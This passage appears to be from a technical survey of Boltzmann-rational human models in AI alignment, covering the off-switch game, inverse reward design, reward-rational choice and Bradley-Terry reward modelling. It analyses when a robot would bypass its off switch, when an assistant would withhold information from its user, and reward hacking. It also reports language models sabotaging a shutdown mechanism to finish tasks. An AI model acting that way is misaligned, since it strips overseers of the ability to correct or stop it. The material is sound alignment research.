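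The Boltzmann-rational model lets us calculate when this would happen. With β = 1, the robot in the papers example stops asking once it is more than about 87 percent sure that the papers are rubbish. With β = 5, the threshold is 99.7 percent, and with a rational owner the robot keeps asking as long as it has any doubt. A robot that learns about its owner from other sources could easily pass 87 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, they note, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

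One reply is that a robot that has learned someone's preferences correctly needs less supervision. A comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) grants that less supervision may be acceptable in that case, but adds that the argument fails if the robot has learned the wrong preferences. A robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream might explain away a request for chocolate as a bias against admitting to plain tastes. This is another way a robot can become impossible to correct, besides the ceiling on inference that Lazarski and Fisac found. Even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly needs an off switch because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that the road ahead is closed.

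Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. Neither reason depends on the logistic form. The classical result about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and other decision rules can give different answers. For example, a robot that ranks options by their worst possible outcome would rather switch itself off than ask a noisy owner about the papers, because asking and acting can both lead to −2. The owner who undervalues the action by 3 illustrates the second reason. This owner presses the switch 99 percent of the time if the papers matter and 88 percent if they don't, so even a robot with the correct model of the owner would learn very little from a press.

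### When human and robot see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may have a reason not to defer even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

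| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code yields 0. If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it yields −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the person agrees only with version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so the optimal assistant bypasses the off switch half the time.

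Garber and colleagues study a version of the game in which the human and the assistant have unequal information and neither makes mistakes. They prove that there is an optimal solution in which the assistant always defers if the human knows everything the assistant observes, and one in which it never defers if it knows everything the human observes. When each observes something the other doesn't know, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can make the assistant defer less often, even though these changes seem likely to have the opposite effect.

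Better information and communication never reduce the payoff, though, and the assistant in the example bypasses the person for the person's own benefit. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average payoff would be 2. The argument for always asking is that a real assistant may be wrong about the payoffs, a possibility the game does not include. Garber and colleagues leave the combination of unequal information and noisy humans to future work.

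*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) includes noisy humans. It examines when a helpful assistant would deliberately give the human less information, even though another action with otherwise identical effects would give more. There are three reasons. First, if the assistant has private information, hiding something can signal it, even to a human who plays optimally. Second, if the human considers only immediate reward, hiding information can lead them to reveal a preference. This reason disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they prefer. Third, if the human is Boltzmann-rational, the noise in their choices can give the assistant a reason to hide information.

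The third reason comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 on half of all days and by 7 on the other half. A person with β = 1 who doesn't know which sort of day it is expects a difference of 4 and picks A 98 percent of the time. A person who does know picks A 73 percent of the time on the first sort of day and almost always on the second. Complete information therefore raises the average error rate from 2 to 13 percent and lowers the average gain over always choosing B from 3.93 to 3.86. An assistant designed to maximize the person's average gain should therefore not reveal which sort of day it is.

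The incentive in this example is small, but it comes entirely from the noise model, since a rational person would pick A either way. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the known difference in reward is small, so an assistant can prevent mistakes by making the difference look larger. Real people may also make worse decisions when they have more information, but probably for other reasons, such as having too much to read. An assistant that relied on the Boltzmann rule could withhold information from someone who would have used it well.

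### When people cannot compare the options

The Boltzmann model can also misinterpret a person who makes no mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who has several goals and no fixed way to weigh them against each other. For example, a person may have to choose between a well-paid job abroad and a worse-paid one near their parents, and find neither better than the other. If pressed to choose, they may pick the first job today and the second tomorrow. Companies that train language models on human preferences often ask people to make this kind of forced choice between two answers.

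A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals as noise. In the off-switch game, a robot that infers a low β has less reason to defer, so a person's difficulty in choosing between two careers would become a reason not to consult them, although most people would want to be consulted on such a decision. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. In the earlier signalling-game paper, they prove that a robot with several utility functions behaves much as before. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is always worse if the human is noisy and the robot is certain.

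Their second proposal is to give the shutdown instruction lexical priority instead of relying on the value of information. This means the robot compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the rest of the task only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can outweigh an instruction to shut down. They motivate this with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is supposed to take precedence.

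If shutdown instructions have lexical priority, the robot obeys them whatever β it assigns to the person giving them, even if its owner is biased or its noise model is wrong. It still has to recognise the instruction, and Carey's robot that confuses two actions would fail to do so. A robot that follows this rule would also obey the toddler in the self-driving car, so someone would have to decide in advance who gets a switch.

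## Inverse reward design

Carey's sign error is dangerous because the robot treats its written reward function as a definitive statement of what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what its designer wanted. They call the written function the proxy reward, and they call the task of inferring the intended reward function from it inverse reward design (IRD).

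In the running example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She tests the robot on maps with dirt and grass, and it behaves well. In use, it meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so the robot drives into it. A robot that knew which maps she had used could have been more careful. Her function is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, because a function without that preference would have produced bad routes on her maps. But those maps had no lava, so the robot can't infer from the function whether she minds it driving there.

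Inverse reward design is inverse reinforcement learning in which the person's only action is to write down a reward function. The alternatives are all the other reward functions the person might have written.

### Two uses of the exponential rule

The robot needs a model of how Alice picks a proxy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential rule twice in that model. Here θ denotes the feature weights of the reward she intends, ψ the weights in her proxy, and f(ζ) the feature totals along a trajectory ζ.

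The first use describes how Alice expects the robot to behave, which she has to predict in order to judge a proxy. "Inverse Reward Design" assumes she expects it to use the maximum-entropy planner of Ziebart and colleagues, which follows ζ with probability proportional to exp(ψ·f(ζ)). F(ψ) denotes this planner's average feature totals on the training map.

The second use describes Alice. The behaviour that ψ produces is worth θ·F(ψ) to her on average, and she writes ψ with probability

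P(ψ | θ) = exp(β θ·F(ψ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ·F(ψ′)) over every proxy ψ′ she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(θ | ψ) is proportional to P(θ) × exp(β θ·F(ψ)) / Z(θ).

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one on dirt and one across grass. Alice can write proxy A, which scores the dirt route 2 units higher, or proxy B, which scores the grass route 2 units higher. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her preferring dirt by 1 unit and to her preferring grass by 1 unit.

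1. Under proxy A, the planner Alice pictures takes the dirt route 88 percent of the time. Under B it does so 12 percent of the time.
2. If she prefers dirt, A is therefore worth 0.88 to her and B 0.12, a difference of 0.76.
3. At β = 1 she writes A with probability 0.68 if she prefers dirt and 0.32 if she prefers grass, so seeing A multiplies the odds for dirt by 2.1. At β = 5 the factor is 45.

If Alice had expected the robot to plan perfectly, the difference would have been 1 and the factors 2.7 and 148. The noise she expects in its planning makes the difference between her options smaller, so her choice is weaker evidence about the true reward.

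### The normalising constant

Bayes' rule always involves a constant that sums over the hypotheses, here the possible values of θ. Sampling methods such as PolicyWalk avoid computing it because they only compare one hypothesis with another, so the constant cancels. IRD has a second constant, Z(θ), which integrates over the possible proxy rewards and does not cancel because it differs between hypotheses. Statisticians call a posterior with this second constant doubly intractable. Z(θ) is especially hard to compute in IRD because each proxy requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do with it. The two constants are easy to confuse, and one referee whose report NeurIPS (2017) published objected that the integral should run over the true rewards instead of the proxies.

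Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans with each one and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate θ itself among the proxies. (The printed formula leaves the exponential off this extra term, presumably by mistake.)

The second approximation replaces Z(θ) with the constant from maximum-entropy IRL, raised to the power β:

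exp(β θ·F(ψ)) / (sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over every trajectory ζ)^β.

This is exactly the probability that maximum-entropy IRL would give to β demonstrations with average feature totals F(ψ). The robot computes how it would behave on the training map with the proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if it had watched Alice behave that way β times. In the two-route example with β = 5, the data are equivalent to 4.4 trips on dirt and 0.6 across grass.

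In the exact posterior, β multiplies θ wherever θ appears, so β is confounded with the scale of the reward, as in IRL. After the substitution, β acts only as the number of demonstrations, and the imagined trips determine the reward's scale.

The substitute also changes the answer. If A and B are the only possible proxies, then under the exact rule, the more strongly Alice prefers dirt, the more likely she is to write A. But the imaginary demonstrations cross the grass 12 percent of the time, which someone with a very strong preference would not do. The best fit is a preference of exactly 2, the figure in the proxy, and at β = 5 a preference of 5 is 3.3 times less probable than that. So on everything the training map can test, the substitute infers roughly the values the proxy gives.

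### Why the lava weight stays unknown

On a map without lava, every trajectory has a lava total of zero. The lava weight in θ is therefore multiplied by zero in θ·F(ψ) and in every term of Z(θ), so it drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. Both approximations preserve this result.

The argument doesn't depend on the exponential form of the Boltzmann model. It works for any designer whose choice of proxy depends only on how the robot behaves in training, at any β. Another NeurIPS referee asked whether IRD could do without the maximum-entropy assumption, and this argument shows that it can for the lava problem.

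The same property makes the robot ignore some deliberate precautions. Suppose Alice does think of lava and gives it a weight of −100, although her test map has none. The weight doesn't change behaviour in training, so the robot stays as unsure about lava as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly accept that reward functions that give the same training behaviour should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. That seems wrong when an engineer chose the weight on purpose, though it seems right when a learning program filled it in by accident.

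The same analysis applies to reward hacking, where a robot scores well by exploiting a loophole. Suppose two sensors both recognise the target and always agree in training. Only the sum of their weights then affects behaviour, so a proxy that puts a weight of 1 on the first sensor and 0 on the second is no more likely than the reverse. If only one sensor recognises a new kind of tile as the target, the tile's value could be anything from 0 to 1, while a tile that both recognise is worth 1 under every hypothesis.

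### Inference and caution in Lavaland

A robot that doesn't know whether lava is good or bad has no particular reason to avoid it. Suppose the shortest route crosses one lava tile, a detour over familiar ground adds a penalty of 2, and the prior makes every lava weight from −9 to 9 equally likely.

| Robot | Value it gives the lava tile | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a proxy with a lava weight of 0 | 0 | Lava |
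| Uses IRD and plans for the average θ | 0 | Lava |
| Uses IRD and plans for the worst of ten sampled θ | −7.4 on average | Detour, 99% of the time |

Inference changes the robot's behaviour here only if the planner is also risk-averse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner that maximises reward under the worst of a set of samples from the posterior. The robot still needs the inference, because without any information about Alice's proxy it would avoid dirt and grass as much as lava. They acknowledge that the cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold if there had been none in training.

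The experiments use a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps are 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The measure is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava. In the two simpler conditions, one for side effects and one for reward hacking, the robot's features indicate the terrain directly.

In the harder conditions, the agent has no lava detector and sees only 50 numbers per tile, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain. The intended values are 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version of the proxy is a linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The other classifies each tile as one of the three and then assigns that terrain's value.

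With either approximation of the constant, the robots that used IRD entered lava less often than those that followed the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the shares but do not give the numbers. With the regression, the results were close to those in the simpler conditions. Training determines only some combinations of the 50 numbers, so rewards that would penalise lava remain likely even though no single number represents it. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method because it must assign lava to one of its existing categories, and there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava tile as a target.

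The IRD robots also planned differently from the literal ones, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement came from inference. A planner that chose the worst sample separately for each step was much more robust than one that chose a single worst sample for the whole trajectory, because the second planner needs one sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can otherwise change which option looks safest. The best one tested in "Inverse Reward Design" was the average feature totals from training, which makes the robot try to behave as it would have on the training map. Some of its avoidance of lava may therefore come from this preference for familiar behaviour. The researchers picked these settings in a preliminary comparison on side effects and reward hacking, two of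 the problems in the main experiment, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

### One environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the designer model to save engineers work. Normally a designer has to find one reward function that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment. The robot then multiplies the proxies' likelihoods, assuming the proxies are conditionally independent given θ.

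They keep the noisily rational designer but drop the noisy planner, so the designer now expects the robot to follow the best trajectory for its proxy reward. They also plan with the average θ instead of for the worst case, which makes their experiments a better test of the inference than the Lavaland experiments.

Thirty people recruited online tuned sliders for a grid world, and 60 tuned them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. Across the two tasks, designing a separate proxy for each environment took 51 percent less time on average than designing a single joint proxy, and led to 70 percent less regret in new environments. Part of this improvement might have come from treating proxies as evidence rather than as the true reward, so Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the joint proxy. That helped in the grid world, but separate design still did significantly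 better in both tasks.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The methods performed about the same when each environment contained only two types or all five. The participants had an easier task than real designers because the experimenters showed them the trajectory they were supposed to produce.

### Asking the designer

A designer's final proxy shows which behaviour is best in training, but little about how the other behaviours compare. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of a program that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the seven-dollar nonstop flight and then stops, without noticing that she never penalised overnight flights. With their method, she instead chooses one reward function from each of several small sets, which include some deliberately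 poor options. The method selects each set to be as informative as possible.

Suppose Alice chooses between two reward functions, one that would buy an eight-dollar daytime flight and one that would buy an otherwise identical overnight flight for six dollars. If she would pay three dollars to avoid flying overnight, the daytime flight is better by 1. If she doesn't mind, it is worse by 2. At β = 0.5, the value they use, she picks the daytime function with probability 0.62 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so seeing her pick it multiplies the odds that she minds by 2.3. Offering a small set of functions also reduces Z(θ) to a few terms, which removes most of the computational problem.

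In simulations, even randomly chosen small sets generalised better than full IRD after as few as five questions, and well-chosen sets did better still. The simulated Alice followed the exponential rule with the same β that the robot assumed, so the results show how well the method performs when the robot's model of her is correct. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that questions about the training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature missing from it, such as lava.

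He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, therefore have the robot propose new environments, choosing those where the designer's next proxy would give it the most information about θ. The current proxy tends to fail in these environments. In a simplified driving task, one proposal was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current proxy caused a crash. A difficulty measure based on distance to obstacles would have rated this road as easy.

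Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution wrote reward functions for the task. The functions they wrote for environments the robot proposed led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those written for random or crowded roads. But the robot can only propose environments its simulator can generate, so it will never propose one with lava if the simulator doesn't include lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines active questions with worst-case planning, so that the robot stays cautious about unknown features while it learns.

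### Designers who repeat a mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their error model is relatively simple and implicitly assumes independent errors. They left systematic errors and tests with real designers to future work.

Some systematic errors are harmless. If a designer always forgets about lava but lava never appears in training, the error doesn't matter because the robot ignores the designer's weight on lava anyway. The error is dangerous when the designer overlooks a hazard that does appear in training.

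Suppose a household robot can take a short route through a puddle or a dry route that earns 1 less reward if puddles are harmless. Driving through the puddle actually damages the floor, which lowers the reward by 3. The designer doesn't think about puddles, writes a proxy that ignores them, watches the robot drive through one, and sees nothing wrong. Assume the only alternative is a proxy that sends the robot along the dry route. At β = 1, a designer who cared about the damage would write the careless proxy with probability 0.12, and one who didn't would write it with probability 0.73. The robot therefore multiplies the odds that puddles are harmless by 6.1.

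More data makes this worse when the designer keeps making the same mistake. If the designer writes a separate proxy for each of five environments with puddles, as in the method of Ratner and colleagues, and overlooks the puddle every time, the odds that puddles are harmless reach about 8,700 to 1. Worst-case planning then gives little protection, because puddles will probably be harmless in all of a hundred samples from the posterior. The same calculation works well when errors are independent. If the designer penalises puddles in four environments and overlooks them in the fifth, the odds are 19 to 1 that puddles are harmful.

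It would help if the robot's model allowed a 5 percent chance that the designer has a blind spot for puddles and will ignore them in every environment. After five carelessly written proxies, the odds that puddles are harmless would be only 5 to 1, and a cautious planner would still take the dry way. However, this change requires someone to think of this kind of blind spot in advance.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the best available evidence on the errors that real designers make. The researchers asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of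 hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the functions led to the right behaviour, compared with 47 percent when the two were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for IRD, and it does support the premise that a reward function may be reliable only in some environments.

Their findings about the cause of the errors fit the model less well. Most participants (83 percent) rated how good each state was in itself, although the agent maximises the total over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out, even though the ranking looks sensible.

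The agent then never eats. Suppose a better reward function would have kept it fed for just 20 steps, each worth one unit. A designer with β = 1 would be about 485 million times less likely to write this function than the better one. A robot using IRD would therefore infer something else, such as that the designer mainly wants the agent never to be thirsty. Because so many designers share the habit, the robot could infer the same wrong goal from several designers' proxies.

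The study also bears on the first exponential, which represents the designer's picture of the robot. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In separate simulations with 5,196 reward functions, the rankings of the functions at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated. A proxy is thus evidence about what worked with a particular learning program as well as on a particular map, and a robot that assumes a maximum-entropy planner may misread it.

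*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal problems. Designers also often have to satisfy someone else's preferences, whereas the designer in IRD already knows θ. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners who had to choose reward functions for another person in this way.

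Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite IRD but seem to have turned to other ways of dealing with a faulty proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on a human-written proxy and corrects the proxy using people's preferences between trajectories. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a range of plausible reward functions that correlate with the written one to a given degree. This second approach keeps the caution of the Lavaland agent but replaces the model of the designer with an assumed correlation, so it needs no β.

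## One choice rule for every kind of feedback

Inverse reward design treats a written reward function as one option that a designer picked from many. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this to most of the other ways people give robots information about their goals, including some that people don't intend as messages. On this view, someone who shoves a robot arm aside or switches a robot off is also making a noisily rational choice.

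### Options and what they stand for

A reward function scores the robot's trajectories, but a shove is not a trajectory and has no score. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe each kind of feedback with two ingredients. The choice set C contains the options from which the robot assumes the person was choosing. The grounding function ψ translates each option into the robot trajectory that it stands for, or into a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability that the person picks option c is then

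P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / (sum of exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))]) over every c′ in C),

where E takes the average if an option stands for several possible trajectories. Three kinds of feedback fit in like this:

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Pushing a moving robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the arm's new position |
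| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned trajectory |

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is about to cross a rug. Crossing is worth 1 more than stopping if the rug is hard-wearing, and 2 less if it is delicate. At β = 1, the owner presses the off switch with probability 0.27 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a press multiplies the odds that the rug is delicate by 3.3. In the original off-switch game, a press determines whether one proposed action goes ahead, but here the robot can also use what it learns about the rug in later decisions.

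The robot's inference can depend as much on the choice set as on the choice. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But "stay there" is also in the choice set, and someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said that, so the robot can infer that the person wants it to go somewhere. The inference also depends on the grounding. Experiments suggest that people training a robot praise or scold it according to what they expected it to do, so Jeon and colleagues ground a scolding in the trajectory that the person expected to see.

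The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and each kind can have its own β. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) used the scheme to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings. Jeon and colleagues don't expect the scheme to cover every kind of feedback, and they had to alter some earlier methods to fit it. They also point out that a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to push it or speak to it, and that the robot could treat this as a further choice with its own exponential rule.

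### Comparisons and reward models

When a person says which of two trajectories is better, the choice set has two members and each stands for itself. The formula becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It is also the standard way to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores to make their picks as probable as possible. If the network scores two answers 2 and 1, the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first is 73 percent. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual pick, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator picks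 the second. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The Bradley-Terry model remains dominant in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the most common training objective for reward models is based on it. But recent authors tend to defend it as a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "deliberately minimal" and a local approximation to a complex process. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that when there are only two options, Luce's requirement about irrelevant alternatives does not force the exponential form, since any increasing function of the difference in reward would satisfy it. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers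 correctly, so an ordinary classifier can replace the formula.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people can violate the assumption by having cyclic preferences or by wanting different things from one another. Disagreement between annotators can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 percent of annotators find a blunt answer better than a tactful one by 2 units, and the other 40 percent find it worse by 5. The blunt answer is worse by 0.8 on average, but with β = 1 it wins 53 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.12 higher. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that when preferences depend on something the learner cannot see, and the pairs are drawn uniformly, training ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than by expected utility.

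*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when annotators' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. A different formula would not necessarily do better. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the average reward from such comparisons, even with two annotators and two options.

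### Options the person never considered

An annotator comparing two answers sees both, so the choice set is known. For a demonstration or a push, the robot has to guess the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

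If the two packets differ by 1 unit and β = 1, ten purchases multiply the odds of a taste for flashy packaging by about 22,000 under the Boltzmann model. But the purchases are no evidence of that taste, just as taking tea is no evidence of preferring it to coffee when the house has run out of coffee.

Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's choice set relates to the person's and by whether the person considered the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot's model rules out, because the robot can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. The table gives the average regret in their simulations, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set. Negative regret means the error helped.

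| | Robot's set too small | Robot's set too large | Sets overlap in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person considered the best option | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set has the best option | impossible | 0.23 | 2.06 |

The simulations used four grids with lava and 24 randomly chosen pairs of choice sets for each kind of error. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own set, while the robot assumed the person followed the Boltzmann rule.

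The worst errors happen when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person knew only two bad routes and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person had rejected. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted long journeys through lava. If the robot's set includes every option the person considered, the robot can at least see that the person avoided something worse.

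The average regret of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, and the median was zero for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets from sets that are too small and sets that are too large cancel out on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This is because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. The −0.04 is also tiny compared with the spread of the results, so it is poor evidence that a set that is too large helps.

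They advise assuming a large choice set, which keeps the exponential rule and changes only the options in the denominator. A large set protects against the disasters in the last column, but it cannot help with the peanuts, where the robot's set is already too large. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they never thought of a trajectory that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had seen and rejected this trajectory, which led to a regret of 0.67. A robot can avoid this kind of mistake only by learning what people overlook, perhaps by asking them.

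### Similar trajectories

A robot with the correct choice set still has to deal with near-duplicate options, the problem Debreu raised. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) imagine two equally good routes, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. If two near-copies of the right-hand route are added, the Boltzmann rule lowers the probability of going left from a half to a quarter.

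This also distorts what a robot learns. Suppose one route passes to the left of a laptop, nine nearly identical routes pass to the right, and the person prefers one side by 1 unit. At β = 1, seeing the person take the left route multiplies the odds of a left preference by 5.9, while seeing them take one of the right-hand routes multiplies the odds of a right preference by only 1.25. A robot using this rule learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives and too little from one with many.

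Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(ξ) is proportional to exp(R(ξ)) / (sum of s(ξ, ξ′) over every trajectory ξ′).

R is the reward with β absorbed into it. The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases along a bell curve as their features diverge. If the three right-hand routes count as identical, each gets a probability of 1/6 and the left route keeps its probability of 1/2. If each is half as similar to the others as to itself, the left route gets 0.4. In the laptop example, full similarity makes both factors 2.7.

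LESS adapts the two-stage rule of Gul and colleagues to continuous features. It keeps the exponential of the reward but abandons Luce's axiom, since adding a trajectory changes the odds between the others. When every trajectory has the same density of trajectories around it, LESS gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann rule.

To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and asked them to choose a route across a grid. One group saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent chose the left. The other group saw one good route on the left and three on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23 percent of the second group would go left. LESS predicted 47.5 percent when it counted the three right-hand routes as one. The actual figure was 41 percent.

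The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But the second group had only 37 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points. A similarity of about 0.65 between the right-hand routes would reproduce the 41 percent, so people may have treated them as partly distinct. Participants also favoured one of those three routes, which neither model predicted.

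The evidence that LESS improves inference is more mixed. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so the advantage of LESS depends on whether people choose as it predicts. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep the mug away from a laptop. Summing over all of the arm's possible trajectories is impossible, so the robot used random samples of them, and the researchers measured how much its inferences varied from sample to sample.

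When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann rule on the laptop task for samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, and no different for 300 or more. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations with unusual features dominated the Boltzmann inference and produced the same answer each time. That answer could have been wrong, but the researchers could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because they did not know the participants' true reward functions.

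The same problem arises with text, such as when a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer. Pitis recommends McFadden's nested logit model, in which, as in the rule of Gul and colleagues, the chooser first picks a group of similar options and then an option within it. Nested logit uses exponentials at both stages, but the odds between options in different groups can depend on the other options in those groups.

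Duplicate answers affect reward models even though annotators usually see only two answers at a time. When annotators disagree, an answer's score depends on its average win rate against the other answers in the dataset, so extra copies of one answer can shift the scores of the rest. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training has this problem. They correct it by giving less weight to answers that resemble others, while keeping the Bradley-Terry formula. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that standard methods can fail badly when annotators choose among four answers instead of two.

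### Estimating β

Jeon and colleagues' formula allows a different β for each kind of feedback, but researchers have usually chosen one value for all of them, often 1. Demonstrations are likely to be noisier than comparisons, because steering a robot with awkward controls is harder than saying which of two routes looks better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether estimating β separately for each kind of feedback is worthwhile.

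Behaviour alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, so Ghosal and colleagues assign people a known reward function, ask them to give feedback as if that reward function were their own, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. In simulations on small grids, five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions were enough for the robot to do about as well as if it had known the true β.

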